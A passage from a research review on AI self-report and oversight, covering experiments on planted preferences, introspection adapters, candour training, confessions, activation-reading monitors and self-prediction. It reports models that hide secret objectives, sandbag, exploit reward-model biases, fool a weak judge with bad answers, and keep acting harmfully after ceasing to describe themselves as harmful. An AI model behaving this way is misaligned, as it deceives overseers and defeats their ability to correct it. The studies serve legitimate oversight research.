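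Suppose Bourne's inferred weights, after rescaling, are −50, 30 and −100, and the model reports −70, −10 and −80. The correlation is about 0.97, even though the model has the direction of the noise preference wrong. A high correlation is easy to get with only three numbers. Plunkett and colleagues calculated the correlation over all 500 weights, which were as likely to be positive as negative, so a model that often got the direction wrong would have scored badly.

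The models had learned the preferences well: the weights inferred from their choices correlated with the planted ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. The weights they reported correlated with the inferred ones at 0.54 and 0.50. Without the training, those last correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense explains very little of the result. A correlation of 0.54 leaves about 70% of the variation in the weights unexplained, though some of that is probably measurement error, because the researchers inferred each character's weights from only 50 choices.

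The researchers then fine-tuned the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The same training also raised the correlations for 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had not planted, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This second improvement is weaker evidence of self-knowledge because common sense can guide both a model's choice of which cereal Jean Valjean would like and its report about that choice. The experiment did not test whether an observer could have guessed the weights equally well.

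Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected. Training on the choices may also have taught the models a description of each character, which they could later repeat. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) say the experiment has strong controls against guessing, but they too point out that stored knowledge could explain the reports. A stored description would still be useful to an overseer for as long as it matched the models' behaviour.

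### Models that rate themselves as harmful

Further training can change a model's behaviour and its self-description by different amounts. A model fine-tuned on wrong answers to trivia questions, or on insecure code, may start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which is a known side effect. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) produced this effect in three sizes of GPT-4.1, then trained the same models on correct answers or secure code to reverse it.

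At each stage they measured harmfulness with 320 provocative prompts, counting the worst of ten replies to each. They also had the models rate themselves from 0 (best) to 1 (worst) on six scales, such as harmless to harmful and honest to dishonest. The average self-rating rose from 0.04 to 0.53 after the harmful training and fell to 0.19 after the corrective training. Across 15 versions of the models, self-rated and measured harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79.

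The trivia models show why this correlation could mislead an overseer. Corrective training lowered their measured harmfulness by about 40%, from 0.71 to 0.43, but lowered their self-rating by more than three quarters, from 0.62 to 0.14. Most of the gap came from the two smaller models, which kept giving harmful replies after they had largely stopped describing themselves as harmful. An overseer who relied on the self-ratings would have overestimated how well the training worked. In the code models, the two measures fell by similar amounts, harmfulness from 0.39 to 0.24 and self-rating from 0.36 to 0.23.

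The rise in self-ratings also does not show that the models had examined their own behaviour. Harmful training may push a model towards playing a villain, and villains in fiction often describe themselves as evil.

### Five forbidden ingredients

A recipe experiment gave a very different result. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to avoid garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar. Some copies learned by imitating 900 recipes in which software had replaced each banned ingredient with a substitute, such as olive oil for butter. Others wrote their own recipes and earned a reward for each banned ingredient they left out. Neither kind of training included a stated rule.

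Agarwal then asked the model four questions about each of 100 new dishes. The first was what it would put in the dish. For the second, the model had to list the ingredients it would use and then any that a traditional chef would use but it would avoid. The third was what a professional chef would use. For the last, Agarwal told the model that it had been trained to avoid certain ingredients and asked which ones it would leave out.

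| Result | Untrained | Imitation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredient lists with none of the five | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| Banned ingredients it named as avoided, out of five | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Answers about a chef that included a banned ingredient | 93% | 36% | 14% |
| Answers that named at least one after the hint | 65% | 19% | 19% |

The trained models followed the rule about nine times in ten but almost never stated it. Agarwal also added 20 questions and answers that named all five ingredients to the imitation data. The score for naming them stayed at 0.16, although answers after the hint improved from 19% to 43%.

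The fall from 0.48 is less meaningful than it looks. The untrained model had no rule to report, so whenever it said it avoided garlic, the report was false. After the hint, it named a banned ingredient 65% of the time, which shows how readily a model's answers follow a suggestion about its training. A model that reported its rule perfectly would not have scored five, because few dishes traditionally contain all five ingredients.

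In another version of the training, Agarwal rewarded the model for leaving the ingredients out when it spoke for itself and for including them when it described a chef. The model learned to include them nearly everywhere and followed the rule in only 3% of its ingredient lists. Yet it had the highest score of all for naming the ingredients it was meant to avoid, 0.76 out of five. The score evidently depends a great deal on how readily a model mentions these ingredients, regardless of whether it follows the rule.

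Agarwal concludes that the trained models had not lost their knowledge of the rule, because a model's answer about what it would use in a dish matched its later recipe 87.8% of the time. Guessing from how often it left out each ingredient would have been right 77.4% of the time. This comparison can't support the conclusion, for two reasons. First, the model left out garlic in only 19% of its recipes, so it can't have been one that obeyed the whole rule 90% of the time, and Agarwal does not say which version it was. Second, listing the ingredients for a dish is a short form of the task itself, so a model can do it consistently because it knows the dish, without knowing that it follows a rule.

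### Why the results differ

GPT-4o is much more capable than an 8-billion-parameter Llama, so size is an obvious explanation for their different results. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau tested this in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) by repeating the preference experiment with five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. All five learned the choices about equally well, with correlations of around 0.9, but only the largest showed signs of learning to report them. The reports of the 4-billion and 8-billion models became negatively correlated with their choices, and nobody has explained why.

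Even the largest model learned to report much later than it learned to choose. After 1,000 training steps, its choices matched the planted preferences at 0.82, but its reports matched its choices at only 0.25. By 3,000 steps, the figures had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. An overseer who tested only the choices would have seen little difference between the two stages. Google's Gemma 4 also gave accurate reports only in its larger version. That version showed no such delay, but in some runs it never learned to report.

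Size cannot be the whole explanation, because much smaller models can report some behaviours. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model to take risks, and it described itself as risk-seeking in all of its answers to the test questions. Larger models scored 0.82 to 0.85 on reporting that they wrote insecure code and 0.56 to 0.72 on Make Me Say. The type of behaviour therefore seems to matter more than a difference of a few billion parameters.

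This may be because language already has words for a taste for risk. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning of this kind can work much like adding a steering vector, which shifts the model's internal state in the same way whatever the prompt. Bozoukov and colleagues found that a single such vector could reproduce nearly all of the self-descriptions in their experiments. A vector that favours risk would make a model choose risky options and also make it more likely to call itself bold. A vector that suppresses the word "garlic" would keep it out of recipes, but also out of the answer to "What do you avoid?" The same mechanism could therefore produce a correct report in one experiment and none in the other.

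The answers about chefs support this explanation. If the models had learned a rule about themselves, they should still have known that chefs use butter, but most of their answers about chefs left out all five ingredients. Make Me Say is a partial counterexample, because GPT-4o learned never to say the codeword during a game and could still name it afterwards. But the conversations it was trained on also all steered towards the codeword's meaning, whereas nothing in the recipe training hinted at garlic.

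The form of the question may matter just as much. Plunkett and colleagues named all five attributes and asked only for numbers, while Agarwal's models had to produce the names themselves. Models in the other experiments also did better when given options, both on the word rules and on the triggers. Agarwal did not ask about the ingredients one at a time. A useful test would ask a compliant model whether it avoids garlic and then whether it avoids onions, so that a model that says yes to everything would fail.

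Letting a model reason before it reports may also help. When Atkinson and colleagues did this with the 32-billion-parameter model, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training, without the early collapse. This comes from a single run, but it suggests that the model had the information before it could report it without reasoning first.

The kind of training made less difference in the recipe study. Models trained by reward named even fewer ingredients than those trained by imitation, but both scores were close to zero. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and it may matter more which of these the training changes. When Atkinson and colleagues trained all 40 layers of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, its reports were poor. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20, its reports became much more accurate and its choices were still good. Training only the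 later layers did not help. The model was large enough to report its preferences, as long as training stored them early enough in the network for later layers to put them into words.

No experiment has planted both a preference for risk and a list of banned words in the same model and asked about them in the same ways, so the explanations are still hard to separate. The most likely main cause of the recipe result seems to be that the model had learned to suppress the words and the question required it to produce them. The model's small size probably made the result worse.

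### From planted behaviour to ordinary learning

Planted behaviours are easier to report than most of what a model learns. They come from narrow sets of examples that all show the same behaviour, and the model is questioned soon after training. In ordinary training, the evidence for any one habit is mixed with much unrelated text. Treutlein and colleagues expected this to make it harder for a model to infer the pattern, though they noted that more varied data might also help.

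Models do much worse at reporting behaviour that nobody planted. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found a correlation of only 0.04 between models' predictions of their own behaviour and what they did. This doesn't contradict the experiments with planted preferences, because a model may be able to report a strong recent change in its behaviour and still be poor at describing the habits it already had.

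The researchers also knew what to ask. A question about risk tolerance names the subject, so the model only has to say whether it seeks or avoids risk. An overseer with no particular suspicion would have to ask something like "Is there anything unusual about you?", and the control models in the trigger experiment show how often the answer might be a false yes. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) reports that even models specially trained to describe themselves often name the right behaviour but make up the conditions under which it occurs.

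A correct report doesn't show how the model arrived at it. Atkinson and colleagues looked for signs that the same parts of a model produced both its choices and its reports. They compared 32 pairs of models. The models in each pair made similar choices, but only one reported its preferences accurately. The parts that mattered for choosing and for reporting were more alike in the accurate models, with an average similarity of 0.34, compared with 0.08 in the inaccurate ones (1 would mean an identical pattern). The two groups' scores overlapped, so the method cannot yet show whether a particular model's report comes from the same source as its behaviour.

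Most of these experiments also planted preferences and habits rather than abilities. A model that can say it likes risk, or how much weight it gives to quietness when choosing a vacuum cleaner, has reported what it tends to choose, which doesn't show that it knows whether it can repair a database. The word rules and number functions are closer to abilities, and the models' reports of them were often wrong or missing even when the models did the task well.

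## Training models to report what they have learned or done

Most of the models in the planted-behaviour experiments had not been trained to describe themselves. When Plunkett and colleagues gave GPT-4o some of this training, its reports improved even for characters the training had not covered. Other researchers have since tried to train reporting as a general skill, so that a model can describe behaviour its overseers don't yet know about. Some train models to describe how fine-tuning has changed them, and others train models to be candid about their instructions and mistakes.

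### An adapter that produces reports

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained one reporting component on hundreds of models with known behaviours, then attached it to models whose behaviours it had never met. The component is a low-rank adapter, a small set of weights added to an existing model. A language model consists largely of big tables of numbers. To a table W, the adapter adds the product of two much thinner tables:

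W′ = W + UV

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers. An adapter of rank 16 has 1,000 × 16 numbers in U and 16 × 1,000 in V, or 32,000 in all. Training changes only these 32,000 numbers and leaves W as it was, so researchers can detach the adapter or use several at once.

Shenoy and colleagues started with one base model, which was Llama 3.3 70B in most of the experiments. To train a behaviour into a copy of it, they usually instructed the base model to show that behaviour, for example by acting as a car mechanic who plays down safety problems. They discarded the replies that didn't show the behaviour and fine-tuned the copy on the rest, with the instruction removed. Each copy consists of the base model plus its own behaviour adapter. They made 682 copies in eight categories. One brings up tidal pools whatever the subject, another always buys the cheapest home, and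 another adds mistakes when a user asks it to fix spelling.

For every copy they wrote descriptions in the first person, such as "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead", and paired them with general questions about unusual behaviour. They then trained a single reporting adapter, R, on many copies together. At each step the software picks a few copies, attaches R to them, asks the questions, and adjusts R to reduce

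L(R) = −average of log P(y<sub>i</sub> | x; M + D<sub>i</sub> + R)

M is the base model, D<sub>i</sub> is the behaviour adapter of copy i, x is a question and y<sub>i</sub> is the correct description of copy i. P is the probability that the combined model assigns to that description, so L falls as correct descriptions become more probable. M and D<sub>i</sub> stay fixed during training. The questions don't reveal which copy is answering, so R can keep L low across hundreds of copies only by making the answer depend on D<sub>i</sub>.

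A second stage is meant to reduce invented reports. The adapter describes copies that the researchers kept out of the first stage, and another model scores each description from 1 to 10 for accuracy. Further training then raises the probability of descriptions that scored at least 7, relative to worse ones. Building the adapter takes a lot of resources, but an overseer can then easily attach it to any new model fine-tuned from the same base and ask what that model does.

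### Familiar and unfamiliar behaviours

The adapters worked best on new behaviours of a familiar kind. In Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the share of correct reports on such behaviours rose with model size, from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion. Without an adapter, the share stayed below 10% at every size, so a higher baseline in the larger models does not explain the rise.

Variety in the training set also helped, up to a point. When Shenoy and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter model on one category of behaviour, it described 20.5% of new behaviours correctly, and with seven categories it described 64.4%. They also tested it on AuditBench, a collection of 56 models that a team including three of the same researchers had trained to behave in 14 concerning ways, such as covertly favouring one country's interests. The share of correct reports there rose only from 1.9%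 to 10.0% with five categories and then levelled off. Developers can include examples of the faults they worry about in the training set, but the AuditBench results give much less reason to expect correct reports of faults they did not anticipate.

The larger Llama adapter did far better on AuditBench, whose models have all had extra training not to admit what they do. It produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models. An automated investigator that could question the models succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter, 53% with the next-best tool, and 44% with the best earlier tool that reads a model's internals. The investigator could submit ten guesses about each model and needed only one to be right, so 59% is not the chance that a single report is true.

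A test on nine models shows how large that difference can be. The models had learned to comply with harmful requests written in code but otherwise behaved normally. Between 7% and 28% of the individual reports, depending on the model, described the problem. When a program condensed many reports into five guesses, one of them was right 57.8% of the time. None of the reports mentioned the code.

The adapter also had partial success with a model that researchers had trained to exploit the biases of a reward model, the program that scores answers during training. Across 100 questions, the trained model reported 16 of its 52 planted habits with the adapter and 2 without it. It never reported the aim that connected those habits, which was to get high scores from the reward model.

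The adapter's main weakness is false reports. When a model has none of the behaviours in the training set, the adapter tends to report one of them anyway, most often when it is attached to the base model. This is a problem because many of the habits an overseer wants to know about are in the base model before anyone builds an adapter. Shenoy and colleagues tested two AuditBench behaviours. The adapter reported them 22% and 26% of the time when they were added after its training, as in normal use, but only 8% and 10% of the time when they were already in the base model. Without an adapter, both models had denied the behaviour every time, so even the lower figures are an improvement, but an overseer would have to pick out the few true reports from many false ones.

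### The earlier method and its limits

The idea of a reporting adapter comes from Diff Interpretation Tuning, which Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested on smaller models in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. They also chose the answer first and then trained a model to match it. For the answer "Harry Potter", they would have a language model write replies as a fan of the books, fine-tune a copy on these replies, and train the adapter to answer "Harry Potter" when asked what topic the copy had been trained on.

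In one setting, each copy had a favourite topic that appeared only after a trigger. A typical copy answered "Are LLMs smart?" by comparing language models to basketball stars, but only if the message began with a code starting with 432. The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on 100 others. In the other setting, each copy learned from 100 invented news stories that expanded on one headline without stating it, and the adapter had to produce the headline. This time there were 8,760 copies for training and 100 for testing. A language model scored the answers for similarity to the correct one on a five-point scale, with these average results:

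| Adapter trained on | Topics, Qwen3-4B | Headlines, Qwen3-4B | Topics, Gemma3-4B | Headlines, Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 | 4.82 | 1.08 |
| News headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 | 1.16 | 4.56 |
| Nothing (no adapter) | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.00 |

The topic results are impressive because ordinary questions almost never revealed the topic. An investigator who asked each Qwen copy 20 questions without the trigger scored 1.38. Only an investigator who knew the trigger could do about as well as the adapter. The adapter also worked on a kind of trigger absent from its training, an invisible character in the message, scoring 4.66 when the character was at the start and 4.58 when it was at a random position.

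But each adapter was almost useless in the other setting. It had learned to answer only one question about one kind of change. Shenoy and colleagues' own adapters generalise more widely, which they attribute to larger models, more varied behaviours and the extra training stage. They consider model size the most important factor.

Goel and colleagues also trained adapters to name the trigger instead of the topic. The adapters got none of 100 right in any of five models, which is no better than guessing a three-digit number. The researchers suggest that a model can reveal a topic by setting off some version of the behaviour, whereas naming the trigger requires working backwards from a detector to the input that activates it. They call this explanation partly speculative, but it fits the fact that Betley and colleagues' models also had trouble naming their triggers. A report that a model sometimes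 does something is much less useful to an overseer when it omits the circumstances.

### Training a model to admit things

A reporting adapter helps with knowledge that a model can't easily put into words, but sometimes a model could easily give the right answer and doesn't. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tried to change this with very simple training. They wrote 385 school-level questions in 12 subjects and used each one twice. GPT-4.1 learned to give the correct answer in one version and a false answer in the other. In both versions, the user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model learned to reply honestly. The 770 examples contained no secrets or instructions to conceal anything.

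The researchers then gave the model longer jobs, each with a hidden objective alongside the user's request and instructions to keep that objective confidential. In one job, the model had to book travel for conference visitors while secretly using only one expensive airline. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model whether it had a hidden objective and scored its answers with F1, which combines the share of hidden objectives the model admitted with the share of its admissions that were true. Ordinary GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden objective, so it scored 0. The trained model scored 0.98 out of 1 and falsely admitted to a hidden objective at most 1% of the time when it had none.

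When asked follow-up questions, the trained model disclosed between 28% and 100% of the details of the objectives, depending on the job, while ordinary GPT-4.1 disclosed none. The trained model usually answered truthfully even when its instructions supplied an innocent cover story, but it failed to do so on one of the four jobs. Claude Sonnet 4 disclosed up to 40% of the details without any such training, so the baseline differs between models.

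Surprisingly, learning to admit mistakes about school biology carries over to admitting a secret plan. Li and colleagues varied the training data to find out why. When the false answers were already in the text and the model was trained only on the admissions, most of the effect disappeared, so it apparently had to learn to make the mistakes as well as admit them. They also used hard questions that the model consistently got wrong. Training it to admit which answers it believed were false substantially increased its later candour, while training it on which answers were actually false had little effect. The method therefore seems to teach a model to report its beliefs, and a candid report will still mislead the overseer if the model is wrong about itself.

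Reduced obedience may also explain part of the result. The training lowered the model's compliance with its developer's instructions from 72% to 61% when a user's instructions conflicted with them. Since the model was instructed not to reveal its hidden objectives, ignoring more instructions would also lead it to reveal them more often. The researchers think this contributed but was probably not the main cause.

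The researchers found no significant change in how often the model completed its hidden objectives or escaped notice by an automated monitor. This stability is useful because training a model on its own record can change the behaviour the model is supposed to describe. It also means that the model became more candid but did not act more safely.

### Confessions with a separate reward

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward models for candour during training. Ordinary training combines many aims in one score, so a model may score higher by hiding a shortcut than by mentioning it. OpenAI had a version of GPT-5 Thinking produce a second output, called a confession, after its answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether its answer complied with each one, and notes any uncertainties. A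 separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. That score never affects the reward for the answer, so the model is not penalised for admitting that it cheated.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote a count after each sentence, apparently to satisfy whoever graded it, but the first sentence, marked 12, had only 11 words. The confession stated that the letter did not meet this requirement.

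Across tests meant to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases on average. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model broke instructions. The share of violations it left unconfessed would be about 9% if it broke instructions half the time, but 44% if it did so one time in ten. OpenAI reports that nearly all the misses occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. The model was therefore rarely trying to mislead, but the mistakes a model doesn't notice are often the ones an overseer most needs to be warned about.

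The reward model scores a confession on how well the evidence in it supports its claim about whether the answer complied, so training doesn't require knowing whether the answer really did. OpenAI assumes that a true account is usually easier to write than a coherent false one. In a further experiment that supports this assumption, the researchers deliberately used a weak judge, which the model could fool, to score both the answers and the confessions. During training the model learned to fool the judge with bad answers, but its confessions became more accurate and eventually admitted nearly all of the failures. OpenAI describes the work as a proof of concept that used relatively little data and computation, so it is unclear whether more training would teach models to fool the judge with their confessions too.

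### Whose report it is

The high F1 score of the model trained for candour is good evidence that it is willing to disclose, but weak evidence of self-knowledge. Li and colleagues also showed this model transcripts of jobs that ordinary GPT-4.1 had done, and asked it about those. It detected hidden objectives almost as well as when it reported on its own work, though it recovered fewer details and cover stories misled it more. The objectives were written in the transcripts, so a candid reader could find most of what mattered without having done the work.

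With an introspection adapter, the information is in the weights, and it is harder to tell where the report comes from. The fine-tuned model may already contain a description of its behaviour that the adapter merely elicits. Alternatively, the adapter may have learned to decode the changes that fine-tuning makes to the weights, even though the model itself cannot interpret them.

Shenoy and colleagues favour the idea that the adapter brings out something already present in the model, because very small adapters also work. In a 14-billion-parameter model, adding one fixed vector at one layer raised the share of correct reports to about 2.4 times what it was without an adapter. A rank-1 adapter at one layer achieved 69% of the full adapter's performance. Such small additions have little room for a decoder, so the rest of the model must do most of the computation that produces the reports. That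 doesn't show that the model used a description of itself before anyone attached the adapter.

Other evidence points towards decoding. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training on a narrow subject changes a model's internal activity in ways an outsider can recognise. An adapter might learn to recognise these changes too. To make this less likely, Shenoy's team mixed ordinary conversations into some of the training data and removed phrases that gave the behaviour away. The reports still depended on the adapter's training data. In versions without the second training stage, adding copies with harmless roles to the training set lowered the average share of correct reports on AuditBench from 40.5% to 25.6%, although the AuditBench models were the same. The researchers suspect that the adapter had become biased towards reporting harmless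 behaviour.

Shenoy and colleagues do not claim that their adapters produce introspection in the strict sense, which requires a model to have access to facts about itself that could not be inferred from its training data alone. For many purposes an overseer can leave that question open, because an adapter with known error rates is a useful decoder whether or not the model introspects. But the error rates have to come from tests on models like the one being examined, and they are little evidence of what the model can do without the adapter. A model that describes a dangerous habit only with an adapter attached may be unable to warn its users about that habit when the adapter is absent.

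### Translating internal activity into text

Some methods deliberately use a tool outside the model to interpret its activations, the numbers it computes while turning input text into output text. *LatentQA* trains a separate decoder to answer questions about a model's activations, using examples with questions and answers that researchers have already written. The decoder may be unreliable on activations unlike those in its examples, and nobody knows the right answers for most of what goes on inside a model.

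Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to do without the answers. They make two further copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a paragraph of text, and the other has to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding it accurately. The researchers measure success by

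FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (variance of the originals)

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0 if the second copy's reconstructions are no better than using the average activation every time, and 1 if they are perfect. The pairs start at 0.3 to 0.4, after some training on summaries of text, and reach 0.6 to 0.8.

A high score does not guarantee that an explanation is true, because the two copies could share a private code. The researchers therefore tested some explanations by experiment. After Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", the explanation suggested that it was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the explanation to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. When the added difference was large enough,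 the model stopped ending the poem with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the endings were odd.

The explanations also include invented details. One explanation of the couplet included a line about a white jacket that was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors usually fit the theme but get the specifics wrong, for example by naming a king from the right dynasty whom the text never mentions. Claims that recur across several neighbouring words are more likely to be true. An overseer can check quotations against the prompt but has no similar record for checking claims about what the model was thinking.

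Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test with a deliberately misaligned version of Claude Haiku 3.5, which had dozens of odd habits that all came from one hidden motive. Automated investigators that could read the model's activations translated into text identified the motive 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% for those that could not. The translations improved the success rate more than fourfold, but the investigators still failed in most attempts. The method also takes a lot of computation, since it generates hundreds of words or word fragments for every activation it reads.

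Using the method from *Natural Language Autoencoders* to describe what fine-tuning has changed raises a further problem, because its translators are trained on one activation at a time, never on the difference between two models. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that a description of a difference is trustworthy only if the translation is compositional, meaning roughly that parts of the activation correspond to parts of the text in a regular way. Nobody had previously tested whether it is. If the translators do not carry over to fine-tuned models, each new version would need its own, which would take considerable resources.

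Anthropic has nevertheless used these translations when testing Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. Its researchers read them for recurring themes rather than single claims, and look for confirmation by other methods before fully trusting a finding. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read only the model's words may miss more. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.

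### Reports of ability

Nearly all of these methods have been tested on dispositions, such as a habit of mentioning tidal pools or a preference for cheap homes. The main experiments by Goel and colleagues come slightly closer to testing ability, because the copies had learned new information. But a model can name the subject of its training without showing how well it learned that subject.

In the candour experiments, GPT-4.1's success at its hidden objectives ranged from 45% to 100%, depending on the job, yet the trained model admitted to having the objectives almost every time. It was reporting what it had been told to do, whether or not it had succeeded. In a confession, the model does report on its success, by judging whether its answer met the requirements, but each confession covers only that one answer.

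Tests for sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability, come closest to producing a report of ability. Shenoy and colleagues attached an adapter to two models that a team at the UK AI Security Institute had trained to sandbag. Ten detection methods had failed to identify these models reliably in the institute's own study. The adapter reported some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of its answers about them and in 15.8% of its answers about AuditBench models with other faults.

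The likelihood ratio is about 2.1, so one such report would raise an overseer's estimate of the chance that a model was sandbagging from 10% to about 19%. Repeated reports would add less than this calculation suggests, because an adapter that is wrong about a model once is likely to be wrong about it again. The adapter also did not identify how either model held back. Even from a correct report of this kind, the overseer would learn only that the model's test scores were too low, not what it could do if it tried.

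A more direct test would use models deliberately trained to different levels of skill. Researchers could train some copies of a model to repair databases well, and train others on just as much text about databases without improving their repairs. They could then teach an adapter to tell the two groups apart and test it on copies trained in an unrelated skill, such as translation. Without the unskilled group, the adapter could succeed just by recognising that the training had been about databases.

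## Asking models to predict their own behaviour, with controls

The models an overseer questions usually have no planted rule or reporting adapter, so nobody knows the correct report in advance. Researchers can still measure what a model does in many situations and compare the results with its predictions. Blandfort and Pawar did this in September 2026 with nine evaluations covering academic knowledge, giving in to a user who is wrong, picking wrong exam answers that earn extra points, demographic bias, lying under pressure, and several kinds of misconduct by agents.

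The study tested twelve model entries. Six were small or mid-sized models. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each entered twice, once with reasoning turned off and once with a little reasoning. The study compared fifteen methods of prediction, some of which never query the model whose behaviour is being predicted.

### Predicting when a model will give in

The sycophancy evaluation illustrates the method. A model answers 20 multiple-choice questions in each of 57 academic subjects. Whenever it answers correctly, the user insists that another option is right. Each subject is a condition, and its measured rate is the share of correct answers that the model then abandons. A hypothetical model that abandons 6 of 15 correct answers in law and 3 of 15 in physics has rates of 40% and 20%.

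The researchers describe the situation to the model and ask how many times out of 100 it would give in and change its answer. They repeat this for each subject and correlate the predictions with the measured rates across the 23 subjects they had set aside for the final test. The correlation shows only whether the model predicts higher rates for the subjects on which it gives in more often.

Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would give in to the user's objections 0% of the time on every subject. A constant prediction cannot rank the subjects, so its correlation was scored as zero. The correlation rose to 0.20 when Llama saw the exact questions and objections and predicted its response to each. Blandfort and Pawar reached 0.37 without asking Llama anything, by averaging how often the other models had given in on each subject.

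Even a perfect predictor would score below 1, because 20 questions give only a rough estimate of each rate. The highest correlation it could expect is called the noise ceiling. To estimate it, the researchers treat the measured rates as true, simulate many pairs of repeat measurements, and calculate

ceiling = √(correlation between repeats)

The square root is needed because both repeats contain noise, whereas a perfect prediction would contain none. If repeats correlate at 0.64, the ceiling is 0.8, so a method that scores 0.4 reaches half the ceiling. The researchers excluded combinations of model and evaluation in which the repeats would correlate below 0.5 or the behaviour never varied.

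The generic control replaces "you" in the question with "capable AI agents in general". If a model has knowledge specific to itself, its answers about itself should predict its behaviour better than its answers about AI agents in general. The table shows the average correlations for five of the methods.

| Source of the prediction | All nine evaluations | Academic knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.06 |
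| The model, about itself, from the exact questions | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, from the exact questions | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Other models, about themselves, from the exact questions (average) | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Other models' measured behaviour (average) | 0.53 | 0.83 |

Seeing the questions helped a great deal. Asking about "you" made little difference, and the gap between 0.24 and 0.28 could easily be due to chance. In a stricter check on preliminary data, the researchers removed "you" from everything before the final question, and the two versions scored 0.37 and 0.38.

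The fourth method has an unfair advantage because averaging several models' answers removes some of their random errors. A fairer comparison scores each model's answers against its own behaviour and against every other model's. The average correlation was 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with other models', so the answers described other models almost as well as they described the model that gave them.

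Models also showed no special ability to use their own records. When a model saw its measured rates on other conditions, its predictions scored 0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.28 from the same records. The six smaller models also read one another's records, and predicted as well from another model's records (0.25) as from their own (0.24). As with skill files, the useful information was in the record and available to any capable reader.

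The models may have known the answers but not admitted to bad behaviour. The researchers tested this with a method from opinion surveys, in which the model says only how many items on a list apply to it. Comparing the counts for lists with and without the sensitive item gives an estimate of how often that item applies, without any single answer revealing it. On the four evaluations tested this way, the correlation was 0.00. A slangy prompt that called the behaviour normal got informative answers about misusing tools, but from only one model.

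### What the models knew about their own competence

The last column of the table bears most directly on competence, because it shows how well a model can predict which academic subjects it will do well or badly in. Models could hardly do this at all from a description alone. In the preliminary data, each of the other five smaller models predicted Llama 3.3's strong and weak subjects better than Llama did, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.50 compared with Llama's 0.07.

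This is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it looks, because models tend to find the same subjects hard. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much there is for a model to know about itself in particular by

self-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

where r is the correlation between the model's rates and the average of the other models' rates, and c is the noise ceiling. If r is 0.83 and c is 0.85, for example, the share is about 0.05. Their estimate for academic knowledge is about 0.04. A model with perfect knowledge of its own peculiarities would therefore have little chance to show it, and the generic question was bound to do nearly as well.

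The models still predicted badly. Predictions based on the average of other models' results scored 0.83, so the results were predictable, but models that saw the exact questions scored only 0.43. Part of the difficulty is that predicting whether an answer will be correct takes more than self-knowledge. A model may predict its answer exactly and still assign high confidence to it when it is wrong.

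The evaluation also covers only part of what an overseer means by competence. It compares subjects within one model, so a model would get no credit for knowing its overall accuracy, even to the nearest percentage point. It also uses exam questions, so it doesn't test whether agents can forecast their success on longer jobs.

A model's failure to predict its own behaviour is more informative where models behave differently from one another. In one evaluation, the model plays an airline's customer service agent, and a user keeps demanding changes that the airline's policy forbids. About 97% of the reliable variation in this evaluation was specific to the model. Models' predictions about themselves scored 0.11 and their generic predictions scored −0.09, but with only seven conditions per model, neither figure is precise. The models had also seen only the start of each conversation.

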